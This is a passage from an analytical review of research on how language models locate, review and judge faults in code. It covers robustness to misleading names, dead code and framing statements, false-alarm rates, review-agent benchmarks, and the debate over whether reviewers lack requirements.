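A bug in a short function with few branches is easier to trace and probably easier to repair. That alone could make models predict coverage better on the bugs they repair, even if they never used those predictions to make the repairs. Cai and colleagues call the relationship correlational and do not claim that better understanding caused the repairs.

Some of the bugs in their data look easy. GPT-5 repaired 169 bugs in all four settings, including the baseline, where it was given no tests. These are 36% of the 465 bugs it repaired with the coverage prompt. The shares for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude are 27% and 31%. If GPT-5 also predicts coverage unusually well on its 169 bugs, they could account for much of the difference in its scores. A simple check would be to exclude them and compare the remaining bugs.

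*How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (2026) found that three models fixed 48 to 71% of the bugs rated easy and 34 to 62% of those rated medium. The association between rated difficulty and repair narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so rated difficulty may matter only modestly. A rating of the whole bug may also not capture how hard its code is to trace, so these results do not settle whether repair depends on predicting what the code does.

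In *CodeMind*, differences in difficulty could explain why each model's successes overlap slightly more than chance would predict. They do not explain the many functions that models repaired but whose output they could not predict, because a function can be easy to repair even when its output is hard to predict. For example, a model can repair `digits` by deleting one word from one line, but predicting its output on 5576543 requires calculating a 23-digit number.

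Cai and colleagues collected only one answer from each model for each prompt. Running each model many times on the same bug would hold the difficulty constant, and the researchers could then check whether successful attempts began with a better trace than failed ones.

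## Locating a fault after the code is rewritten

A model can repair a function without finding its bug. Fault localization tests more directly whether the model has found the bug, because it has to name the faulty line. In two experiments, researchers seeded faults into working programs, asked models for the faulty line, and asked again after rewriting the programs without changing their behaviour. A model that has worked out what the code does should find the fault both times.

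The results look contradictory. *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* (Haroon, Gill and colleagues, 2025) found that after the code was rewritten, models could no longer locate 81% of the faults they had located before. A 2026 revision, covering ten models and 750,013 tasks, reports 78%. In October 2026, Daxerer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on newer models, and even the weakest located 96.7% of the faults in the rewritten programs.

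### Faults lost after harmless changes

Haroon and colleagues started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each with a description of what it should do. They excluded programs of fewer than 50 lines, and the average was about 250. Into each program they put a fault on a single line:

- a loop that runs one step too few or too many
- a `return` in the wrong place
- a swapped arithmetic operator, such as minus for plus
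- a swapped logical operator, such as "or" for "and"

The 2025 version tests nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on about 575,000 tasks. In each task, the model received a program and its description, was told that the output was wrong, and had to name the line responsible.

Even before any rewriting, the nine models missed on average 74% of the faults that at least one of them could find. Accuracy varied widely with the kind of fault. In Python, Claude 3.7 Sonnet located 83% of the misplaced returns but only 10% of the swapped logical operators.

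In the second phase, the researchers tested each model only on faults it had already located, because a correct answer shows that the description was good enough for that model to find the fault. They changed the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again in a fresh session. They had the model under test write the false comments, misleading names and dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) for these changes.

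| Change | Share of previously located faults that the models located again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 28.7% |
| Misleading comments | 24.6% |
| Misleading comments and names | 22.7% |
| Dead code | 18.5% |
| Functions in a different order (Java only) | about 17% |
| Misleading comments and names, plus dead code | 15.8% |

Much of the loss seems to have little to do with what the words in the program suggest about its purpose. Dead code made the models lose more faults than misleading names and comments did, though names and comments are more direct clues to purpose. Reordering the functions also made the models lose faults, and it adds no words. The figure for reordering is less striking than it looks, because models could still locate few of the Java faults after any kind of change.

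The false comments also varied in plausibility. One example in the paper, "Summon ancient dragons", is unlikely to mislead any reader. Another fits the idea of reading for intent much better. A program for a grid-based game had a loop that stopped one row too early, and the false comment described the program as filling in "each cell" of the grid. A reader who believed the comment would have no reason to check where the loop ends. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had located the fault before, now named the wrong line.

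The models located fewer faults when Haroon and colleagues repeated a change within the same program. After one change, the models still located 43.0% of the faults in Python and 14.8% in Java. After eight repetitions, they located 27.6% and 6.7%.

The fault's position also made a large difference. Haroon and colleagues placed faults in all four quarters of the programs, but 60% of the faults that models located were in the first quarter and only 13% in the last. They suggest that models lose context or pay less attention further down. However, position had no significant effect on GPT-4's summaries in the study by Khatib and colleagues. Those summaries didn't need line numbers, whereas Haroon and colleagues accepted only the exact line. If the prompt did not number the lines, a model that recognised a fault on line 200 might have answered 197 and been marked wrong, and such errors would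 be more common towards the end of a long program. QwQ-32B sometimes gave line numbers beyond the end of the program, so at least that model had trouble with the numbering.

### N-Queens under a false name

The paper's main example is the N-Queens puzzle, in which a program has to place N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two attack each other. The program fills the board column by column and checks each new square against the queens already placed. The faulty loop is the one that follows the diagonal down and to the left:

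```
for i, j in zip(range(row, n-1, 1), range(col, -1, -1)):
    if board[i][j] == 1:
        return False
```

The `n-1` should be `n`. As written, the loop never reaches the bottom row. On a 4 × 4 board, the program therefore accepts queens in rows 2, 4, 3 and 1 of columns 1 to 4, although the queens in columns 2 and 3 attack each other.

GPT-4o located this line. Haroon and colleagues then renamed the function from `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment that the function checks how many queens are on the board. The prompt still described the real puzzle, but GPT-4o now identified `result.append(list())`, which starts a new entry in the list of solutions, as the faulty line.

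The false name may have led the model there, because a line that builds a list looks out of place in a function that counts queens. That would be a mistake about the intended behaviour, S(x), rather than about what the code does. Misleading names can thus damage localization even when the model isn't reading for intent.

The names may also have had no effect on the answer. The paper shows one answer for each version, and GPT-4o might have named a different line if the researchers had asked about the first version twice.

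### What an unchanged rerun would lose

The same doubt applies to the main result. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model that finds a certain fault in 60% of runs has a 40% chance of missing it on a second run, even if it found the fault the first time and the program hasn't changed. Haroon and colleagues report no rerun of the unchanged programs and don't give the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Their 81% therefore includes an unknown number of faults that the models would have missed on a second run anyway.

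Their rule for selecting faults makes this worse. It keeps faults that a model found by luck and is unlikely to find again, but drops those it missed by chance. A fault that the model finds only after the change therefore can't offset one that it no longer finds, so even a change with no effect would appear to make the model worse at finding faults.

If p is the chance of finding a given fault in one run, the share of located faults that an unchanged rerun would find again is the sum of p² over all faults, divided by the sum of p. No faults are lost when every p is either 0 or 1, and the loss is largest when all faults are equally hard to find. With an average p of 26%, the loss could then reach 74%, which is close to the reported figure.

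The faults varied in difficulty, and the first-phase results allow a tighter estimate because they give each model's success rate for each kind of fault. If the four kinds were equally common and all faults of one kind were equally hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would, in a rerun on unchanged code, find about 75% of the Python faults it found the first time. The average for the eight models tested on the full data would be about 45% in Python and 24% in Java. These are minimum figures, because faults of the same kind surely differ in difficulty, which raises the share that a model finds both times.

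After one change, the models kept 43% of the faults in Python and 15% in Java. The Java figure is well below the minimum, so the changes must have caused some of the loss if the assumptions are roughly right. In Python, the first change might have caused much of the loss or almost none. The further decline from one change to eight is better evidence that the changes cause losses, since a rerun should lose about as many faults however many changes were made.

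Other studies confirm that answers vary between identical runs, but they don't show how much answers vary in this case. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found unstable answers even with the same prompt and temperature, especially on complex project code when the prompt contained no bug report. Results on security flaws range widely. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, 134 of the models' 158 findings of known flaws appeared in all five runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave the same results in all three runs.

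De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, avoided the problem by comparing success rates over all bugs instead of only those that a model had already repaired. They asked seven models to repair Java bugs, with ten separate prompts for each original bug and ten for each rewritten one. On Defects4J, success fell by 4.1% for GPT-4o and by up to 16% for the other models. These figures are far below the 81% reported by Haroon and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4o, but De Koning and colleagues' task should be easier. They supplied the faulty function by itself, a failing test and the record of how it failed, and they made only changes that people had rated as natural, such as replacing a name with a synonym.

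They also found that models whose performance dropped more after the code was rewritten tended to be more familiar with the original bugs, judging by how well they predicted the text. A model that has memorized a published fix may fail to recall it once the code looks different. It could therefore miss a fault without misreading the code or being misled by a false name.

### Nearly every fault found

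Daxerer and colleagues took 150 Python solutions to LeetCode problems and seeded up to five faults into each, one at a time. Like Haroon and colleagues, they used off-by-one errors and changed arithmetic and logical operators. They also replaced variables with other variables and return values with constants, but didn't misplace `return` statements as Haroon and colleagues did. They kept only faults that made at least one test fail, which left 610 faults in 144 programs. The typical faulty program had about 13 lines.

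One of the programs should compute the best profit from buying and selling a stock. It goes through the prices and subtracts the lowest price so far from the current one. The seeded fault changes this subtraction to addition. Because the lowest price starts at infinity, the faulty version returns an infinite profit for any list that contains a price. Anyone who works through a single step will notice this, so at least some of these faults were easy to find.

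The researchers then rewrote the programs with five recipes:

- Rename replaces variable names with single letters.
- State and literals writes constants in roundabout ways, such as `7 - 7` for 0, and splits statements over several lines.
- Control flow replaces ordinary loops with more explicit ones, adds dead code and puts two negations in front of conditions.
- Distractors adds dead code, conditions that are always true and generic comments such as a warning not to modify the code.
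- Maximal mix chains together 14 steps of this kind.

The researchers used a rewritten program only if its correct version still passed every test and its faulty version still failed at the same point. Agents based on Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 then looked for each fault twice. Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 are OpenAI models, and Qwen 3.8 is an open model the researchers ran themselves.

| Model, without tools | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Control flow | Maximal mix |
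|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | not listed separately | not listed separately |

The other three recipes changed accuracy by between -1.0 and +0.1 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Rename comes close to testing reading for intent directly, because it removes the names in a faulty program but keeps the description of its purpose. If the names had been causing the models to miss faults, accuracy should have risen. It didn't, though a model that already finds 98% of the faults has little room to improve. Rename also changed only variable names, and function names seem to affect models more.

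The rewriting did cause some errors. In Control flow and Maximal mix, Luna 6 gave 91 wrong answers about faults that it had located in both runs on the original program. In 71% of these it blamed a condition with a double negation, although such conditions made up fewer than 8% of the lines. The share for Qwen 3.8 was 68%. Daxerer and colleagues explain that some of the seeded faults add or remove a negation and the prompt says that there is a bug, so a reader may take the strange condition for the fault. This is roughly the opposite of reading for intent, because the model sees correct code that looks wrong and does not work out that it behaves as it should.

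### Where the gap comes from

Most of the gap between the two studies existed before anyone rewrote the code. On the original programs, the models in the earlier study missed 74% of the faults that at least one model could find, while the models in the later study missed at most 2% of all faults.

The selection rule also makes weak models appear far more fragile than strong ones. A model that finds 98% of all faults can lose at most about 2% of them in an unchanged rerun, whereas one that finds 26% can lose up to 74%. Daxerer and colleagues' data allow a comparison on nearly the same terms. In the two most harmful recipes, Luna 6 lost about 4% of the faults it had located in both earlier runs, and Qwen 3.8 lost about 3%. Even on the stricter measure, the new models' losses are far below 78%.

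Newer models are probably the largest part of the explanation. Daxerer and colleagues note that most models in the earlier study date from March 2025, and several were small. *TREAT* (2025), which tested models on a range of coding tasks, found that rewriting the code or adding misleading text lowered performance by less than 3% on average for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by more than 20% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Its researchers attribute the difference to reasoning. In the study by Haroon and colleagues, the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did worse than most others, but it was only one model, and it was the one that invented line numbers.

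Program length must also matter, since 13 lines offer far fewer places to go wrong than 250. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports that adding too much surrounding code in its repair experiments sometimes led the model away from the fault's true location. When given additional related files for a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, a model changed one of those files and left the real fault alone. The Distractors recipe, however, made programs about five times as long without hurting the newer models' performance. But padding is easier to ignore than working code, and 65 lines is still short by the standards of the earlier study.

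Solutions to LeetCode problems are widely available online, which gives the models a further advantage. A model that has memorised the usual solution can compare it with the program line by line and find where they differ, without working out what the faulty version returns. Daxerer and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have recognised the problems even after the code was rewritten, because the description did not change.

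Single-letter names only remove information, but Shen and colleagues found that false names can also pull a model's answers towards the wrong meaning. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that earlier work on much older models also found misleading names more harmful than random strings. None of the five recipes contains a name or comment that misstates the program's purpose, so Daxerer and colleagues' results don't show that Luna 6 or Sol 6.1 would withstand one.

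But false names can't explain much of the gap, because they were the least harmful change in the earlier study. Dead code is a better comparison, since both studies used it. After researchers added dead code, the earlier models located only 18.5% of the faults they had found before. The newer models lost at most one percentage point in the Distractors recipe, which combines dead code with other clutter.

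Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Running GPT-4o on the LeetCode programs, or Luna 6 on the longer ones, would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the programs. Either test should include a second run on the unchanged code.

### Running the code instead of reading it

Running a program can show a reader that they have misjudged what it does. Daxerer and colleagues repeated the localization task with two kinds of tool. A probe is a short script in which the agent calls the program on inputs of its choice and looks at the output. A debugger lets the agent pause the program as it runs, go through it line by line, and inspect the variables. In one setting the tools were optional, and in another the prompt included an instruction to gather evidence by running the program before deciding.

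The table gives the results for the rewritten programs and the average number of tokens (word fragments) the model processed per run.

| Model | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools | Tokens, no tools | Tokens, optional | Tokens, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 2,000 | 3,300 | 55,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 5,000 | 38,300 | 73,500 |
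| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1,700 | 4,900 | 32,200 |

Encouraging the agents to use tools removed 63% of Luna 6's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen 3.8's. The improvement was greatest in the two recipes with double negations, where running the program shows that the strange condition works. But across the three models, runs with tools took five to eight times as long and cost three to five times as much. Sol 6.1 without tools was more accurate than either of the other models with them, and it took about 5 seconds per fault, compared with 47 for Luna 6 and 350 for Qwen 3.8.

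The debugger itself added little. When the tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in at most 6% of runs but kept most of the benefit. Qwen 3.8 and Sol 6.1 almost always ran probes. Sol 6.1 ran them in 98% of its runs, although it rarely needed them.

Tools helped more on harder code. In earlier work by Daxerer, which the paper cites, models had to repair LeetCode programs that he had deliberately made hard to read. Optional tools raised Qwen 3.6's success rate from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

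Running the code supplies the actual behaviour, C(x), so the agent no longer has to estimate it and can't substitute the intended behaviour. This should prevent any misses caused by reading for intent, but it should also prevent ordinary tracing errors and misplaced suspicion of double negations. The improvement therefore shows that many of the remaining errors came from misjudging what the code does, but not why the models misjudged it.

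Even that conclusion needs some caution. Luna 6 used no tool in 88% of the runs where tools were optional, and nearly half of its 1.5-point gain came from those runs. They executed nothing, so that part of the gain must come from the longer prompt or chance. The encouraged setting also gave the agents an extra instruction and many more turns to reconsider.

Running the program shows its actual output, but the model still has to determine what the output should be. Most of the probe scripts printed the output without checking it against an expected value, so the agents had to judge for themselves whether it was right. Only 1% of Sol 6.1's scripts and 26% of Qwen 3.8's contained such a check, although every problem description came with worked examples. Judging the output is seldom difficult on LeetCode problems, which specify the answer exactly.

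### A bug announced in advance

Both studies described the intended behaviour to the models and told them that the program was wrong. Daxerer and colleagues also told them that it contained exactly one injected bug. A model told this can't approve the code, so it has to name a line, and it can pick the oddest one if nothing else stands out. The studies therefore don't measure whether a model would notice a bug without being told there is one, and neither does the repair task in *CodeMind*.

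Telling a model that the code contains a bug probably affects its answer. In Twist and Zhang's experiment, that statement alone led models to include more useful information about the bug in their summaries. A model that locates 98% of faults when asked to find them might accept many of the same programs if asked only whether they were ready to use. Conversely, a model that identifies a double negation as the fault when it has to name one might not flag it in an ordinary review.

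As with *CodeMind*, mixing in correct programs and not telling the model that there is a fault would settle this. Daxerer and colleagues already have a correct version of every program, rewritten with the same recipes. They also know which faults each model located when it was told to look, so they could count how many of the defects it missed without being told were ones it was able to find.

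## Judging code against a stated purpose

Unlike the models in the localization studies, a reviewer in ordinary code review isn't told whether there is a bug, so it can either approve flawed code or reject correct code. Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen tested for both mistakes in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* and found that most models rejected correct code far more often than they approved flawed code. If the models were reading code for its intent, they should have approved flawed code more often instead.

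### A yes-or-no question about short functions

Jin and Chen gave five models descriptions of Python functions, each with an implementation, and asked whether the code did what the description required. The models had no tests and could not run the code. Each of more than 700 tasks appeared once with correct code and once with faulty code, so a model could not do well by always approving or always rejecting.

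The tasks came from HumanEval, using the HumanEvalPack functions that also appear in *CodeMind*; MBPP, which contains simple programming tasks; and QuixBugs, which contains algorithms with known defects. The table gives the share of faulty programs each model accepted (missed) and the share of correct programs it rejected (false alarms) when it could answer only yes or no.

| Model | HumanEval, missed | HumanEval, false alarms | MBPP, missed | MBPP, false alarms | QuixBugs, missed | QuixBugs, false alarms |
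|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 3.7% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% | 26.2% | 6.6% | 58.5% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 10.3% | 34.7% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% | 35.9% | 5.3% | 60.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 3.6% | 74.7% | 27.5% | 52.5% |

GPT-4o rejected 43 correct HumanEval functions. Reading for intent can't explain these false alarms, because a model that assumed code does what its author meant would have approved correct code. The false alarms are therefore evidence against a general bias of this kind, but GPT-4o could still have read other functions for their intent, including some of the few faulty ones it accepted.

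A comparison with *CodeMind* also weakens the link between wrong predictions and missed defects. GPT-4-Turbo mispredicted the output of 22% of the faulty HumanEvalPack functions, but GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of the faulty functions. If the two models predict output about equally well, GPT-4o rejects most of the faulty functions whose output it would mispredict. It may detect a suspicious line without determining how it affects the result.

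Some of the faults were conspicuous. One MBPP function should count a number's digits by removing them until the number reaches 0, but the faulty version loops `while n != 12`, and the 12 looks out of place in a digit counter. Every model except Llama missed at least twice as large a share of the defects in QuixBugs as in HumanEval. The familiar algorithms in QuixBugs may encourage reading for intent, but the benchmark is small and the researchers did not ask the models for any outputs.

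Vague descriptions could account for some of the false alarms. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may implement just one of several reasonable readings of the requirement. If a model checks the solution against a different reading, its objection is counted as an error even though it is defensible.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In a second prompt, the model also had to explain its verdict briefly. In a third, if its answer was no, it had to explain the problem and correct the code. The table gives the results on HumanEval.

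| Model | Missed, explanation | Missed, explanation and fix | False alarms, explanation | False alarms, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.2% | 0.6% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3% | 5.5% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 14.6% | 4.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 6.1% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

The longer prompts mostly led the models to report flaws in correct code rather than overlook real ones. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it answered only yes or no. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost none of the faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones. Mistral, however, missed more than twice as many HumanEval defects when it had to explain its answer without fixing the code as when it answered only yes or no.

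Both longer prompts asked for the verdict first. If the models kept to that order, they rejected the code before explaining why, so the request itself, rather than the explanation, must have changed the verdict. A prompt that sets out what to do after a "no" may suggest that "no" is the expected answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a model judges better when it traces the code before deciding.

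The smaller differences are also unreliable. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt, as the baseline for a later experiment. In that set, Claude's false alarm rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%. Gemini's apparent increase over the yes-or-no prompt disappears with the second figure. GPT-4o's rate was 70.7%, close to its earlier 73.2%, so its increase remains.

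### What the models objected to

The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main complaint. Four complaints covered 87.2% of them:

- faulty logic or missing steps, often without an example of an input that fails (48.2%)
- a requirement that the description does not contain (14.1%)
- a mistake at a boundary, such as `<` where the model wanted `<=` (13.2%)
- a misreading of the description (11.7%)

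In the model of the missed defect, the complaints about logic and boundaries suggest a wrong estimate of what the code does, Ĉ(x), while added and misread requirements give a wrong estimate of what it should do, Ŝ(x). On that reading, the language model misjudges what the code does in about 61% of the explanations and what it should do in 26%. But many of the vaguer complaints about logic may involve no estimate of either value, because a language model can call an algorithm wrong without considering any input.

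Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o, judging consistency, found 61 contradictions in its own answers, and in 93% of them it had rejected the code and then described it as correct. This would be expected if the model answered "no" first and then couldn't find a fault. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it had approved code while describing defects in it. These resemble the cases in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* where GPT-4 mentioned a flaw but dismissed it, though the count does not separate real defects from imagined ones.

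A model may correctly reject a faulty program but explain the fault poorly. When the models rejected faulty programs, their explanations matched the recorded symptom in at least 91% of cases but the recorded type of bug in only 38 to 75%. The bug-type figures probably understate the quality of the diagnoses. For the digit counter, a model identified `while n != 12` as the problem and said the loop should continue to 0. The evaluator marked this diagnosis as a mismatch because the model called the bug missing logic, while the recorded type was a wrong value.

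The model found the defect in that function, but its account of what the code does has a different mistake, which the scoring overlooked. The model claimed that the loop stops too early on three test inputs. That is true of 12345, which shrinks to 1234, then 123, then 12. But 11223305 and 4123459 never become 12 as they lose digits, so on those inputs the loop should never end.

Jin and Chen also tried a filter that runs the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests, and overturns a rejection when the fix is unnecessary. On HumanEval, the average false alarm rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the miss rate rose by at most 2 points for any model. The tests include the benchmark's own, which the correct programs already pass. The filter is useful where good tests exist, but it replaces much of the model's judgement instead of improving it.

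### The same code with different statements around it

Asking for a fix is one way a prompt can change the verdict without changing the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this effect systematically for vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker can exploit. They gave eight models the same code with either a reassuring or an alarming statement. The C and C++ set contained 435 vulnerable code samples and 435 harmless counterparts, so the researchers could measure false alarms as well as detection.

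The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the alarming and the reassuring version. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the eight models. A positive number means the model flagged more code after the alarming statement.

| Subject of the statement | Vulnerable code flagged | Harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The author's standing in security | −4 to +24 | −6 to +25 |
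| The author's record in other matters | 0 to +46 | −3 to +45 |
| What is at stake in the review | +14 to +36 | +19 to +37 |
| How the task is worded | +6 to +30 | +8 to +30 |
| An explicit earlier verdict | −9 to +41 | −14 to +45 |
| The outcome of an earlier check | 0 to +22 | −1 to +22 |

Most models responded in the expected direction, but not all. GPT-5.2's detection rate was 9 points lower after an explicit earlier verdict of "vulnerable" than after one of "safe". Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate barely changed on average with the author's seniority, but the model found 12 vulnerabilities only with the junior author and 15 only with the senior one.

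The researchers compared each statement with a neutral prompt to see which one had the effect. When the statements described what was at stake, the reassuring version lowered detection by an average of 25 points and the alarming version left it almost unchanged. When they varied the wording of the task, the alarming version raised detection by 16 points and the reassuring one lowered it by about 4. Of 144 differences across C and C++, Java and Python, 133 were statistically significant, and repeated runs on a subset varied by only about 3 points.

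Shahriar and colleagues found that the alarming statements did not help the models tell vulnerable code from harmless code. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together by almost the same amount. In every condition, about half of the flagged code was vulnerable, which matched the proportion in the whole set. When the prompt named a senior security engineer as the author, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict to "vulnerable" on nine pieces of vulnerable code, but it identified the actual vulnerability in only two. The models' explanations were limited to ten words, which may have limited how carefully they reasoned.

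This way of missing a defect differs from reading for intent. The names and comments in the code were the same in both versions, so any purpose a model inferred from them was the same too. The added statements did not describe what the function should compute. They seem to have changed how readily the model reported a defect, or how closely it examined the code, and either change could happen without the model substituting S(x) for C(x).

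A comment can lead a reviewer both to trust the code and to read it for its intent, because it is both a claim about the code and a clue to its purpose. Asking the reviewer what the code returns would still help to tell the two apart. A reviewer who approved `count_positive` because they trusted an earlier check may have no belief about what it returns on [0, 3, -1], and could well get 2 if asked to work it out. A reviewer who read it for its intent would answer 1.

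Trust had more influence where the code was harder to judge. Statements about the author changed detection by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that require following the program's state or unusual branches, and by 9 points for those with a recognizable pattern. Shen and colleagues similarly found that names mattered less when nearby code made the answer clear. Models seem to rely on other information, such as names or statements about the author, when they can't reach an answer from the code.

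### How many real defects review agents miss

Short functions with complete descriptions are much easier to review than changes to large projects. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced each of 174 bugs from established open-source Python projects to the change that introduced it. An agent then reviewed that change without knowing where a bug might be. GPT-5.2 found 27.0% of the known bugs in a single pass and 32.8% when it criticized and revised its own review.

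All of these bugs got past the original review, so the set leaves out defects that people caught in time. This makes a detection rate of one third less poor than it sounds. Only 4 to 5% of GPT-5.2's comments identified the known bug, but the others were not necessarily false alarms, since a change can contain other real problems.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a revision, covers more systems. The best still find about a third of the known defects, and the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist finds 8.1%. Self-criticism lowered the share of useful comments from 84% to 66% for GPT-5.2 in the first version, but raised it for every model in the second, which used different judges and a different scoring prompt.

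*CR-Bench* does not establish why agents miss defects. It sorts bugs by type, effect and severity, but not by the mistake that led the reviewer to miss them. Pereira and colleagues suggest that agents do badly on some types because the change alone does not contain enough context, but they did not test this. They also did not ask the agents what the code would return, so the results can't show how many misses come from reading for intent.

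Newer agents do considerably better on other collections. Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), using 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from proprietary projects at one company. The agents could explore the whole project and saw each change's title and description, but were not told that it contained a bug. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, described the known bug in one of its first five comments for 71.9% of the open-source changes. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards.

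The agents spent most of their effort reading and searching. Even the Claude Opus 5 agent ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. In a qualitative analysis, Yang and colleagues found that some agents had trusted misleading descriptions or comments, while others had overlooked how the rest of the project or an outside library behaved. The first failure resembles the one Lam and colleagues produced with false comments, but the examples in the qualitative analysis do not show how common it is.

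Detection rates for security defects vary just as widely. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that eight recent models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities in 265 real changes. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 reported few defects and so missed many in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests review over several rounds of discussion. The excess of false alarms in Jin and Chen's experiment is therefore not a fixed trait of language models.

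### Do reviewers lack the requirements?

Andrew Stellman, a software developer writing for O'Reilly in 2026, argues that a reviewer without requirements can ask whether code looks right but not whether it does what it should. He calls this limit the "intent ceiling". On this view, reviewers miss defects because they know too little about the code's intent, rather than because they rely on it too much.

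Stellman's simplest example is an app he had an AI system build to tell him when to leave for the bus. The app predicted the arrival time perfectly, but for a bus going in the wrong direction. Nothing in the code looked wrong, because only Stellman knew which way he wanted to go. A more serious case is a web service that lets any logged-in user delete another user's data because nobody wrote down that only administrators may do so.

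Stellman also describes a bug in Gson, a widely used Java library for JSON. Gson was supposed to reject data that gives the same key twice, but accepted it if the first value was null. His review tool derived requirements from users' reports, some of them from 2016, then found the bug and wrote a failing test. The project accepted the fix. This is good evidence that requirements can lead a reviewer to a real defect, but Stellman does not describe a comparison run without them. The reports may also have directed the tool to the right part of the code. Stellman has an interest in the result, since he wrote the tool and has applied for a patent on parts of the method.

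His claim that a reviewer without requirements cannot find about half of all security defects relies on Gary McGraw's 2006 division between coding mistakes and design flaws, and on the detection rates of older analysis tools. Those tools look for known patterns, whereas a language model can also guess the code's purpose from names, comments and common practice. The experiments with misleading names show that models do this readily, so a model might well question the missing administrator check without a written rule. But guessing can also cause errors. About one in seven of the unjustified rejections in Jin and Chen's study rested on a requirement that the model had added itself.

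The model with C(x) and S(x) separates the two explanations. Imagine one reviewer who traces `count_positive` correctly but doesn't know whether zeros should count, and another who knows the purpose but reads the code for its intent. Both approve the function. They should respond differently to help:

| What the reviewer receives | Reviewer who lacks the requirement | Reviewer who reads for intent |
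|---|---|---|
| The code alone | Approves | Approves |
| A clear statement that zeros do not count | Finds the defect | Still approves |
| The actual output, 2, on [0, 3, -1] | Still approves | Finds the defect |

In some experiments, the reviewers already had a statement of the code's purpose. The weaker models in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* accepted many flawed programs despite having the specification, and Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty QuixBugs programs. A missing requirement can't explain those misses, although a misunderstood one could. GPT-4o and Claude missed few defects in short functions when they had a description, whereas agents miss many in real projects, where the purpose is often unwritten. That fits Stellman's view, but real changes are also longer and their bugs less obvious.

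The progress on CRBugBench is harder to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the open-source bugs, and one based on Opus 5, released five months later, found 71.9%. The newer agent must therefore have found at least 46% of the bugs that the older one missed, without being given more requirements. Some of the public fixes might have been in the training data, but Yang and colleagues observed a similar improvement on the proprietary code, which they are certain was not.

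Performance on that proprietary code was still up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of its bugs could not be inferred from the change alone. This is evidence that reviewers need context, which is different from requirements. A reviewer who hasn't seen how another file handles an empty list lacks information about C(x) that a statement of purpose would not supply.

*CR-Bench* could easily include bugs that depend on an unwritten requirement, even though its builders used a language model to filter out defects that a reviewer could not have detected. Pereira and colleagues state that this filtering removed cases requiring outside context. If it did, missing requirements could explain few of the remaining misses. But the filtering instruction printed with the first version mainly separates corrections of wrong behaviour from new features, refactoring and other changes.

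Both explanations apply to Stellman's remedy, in which the AI system lists every behaviour it observes in the code, then derives requirements from that list and the project's documents. If the system traces `count_positive` accurately, it may record that the function counts zeros, and the defect becomes a requirement unless a document contradicts it. If it reads the function for its intent, it records that the function counts only positive numbers. That requirement is correct, but the system will find the defect only if it then reads the same line for what it actually does.

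## Tests written from faulty code

Code reviewers and test writers both have to decide what a program should return. Test inputs are easy to generate automatically, but software can't calculate the right result for each one without information about what the program is for. Barr and colleagues describe this as the oracle problem.

The cheapest way around it is to run the program and record the answer. For `count_positive`, that produces the following test:

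```
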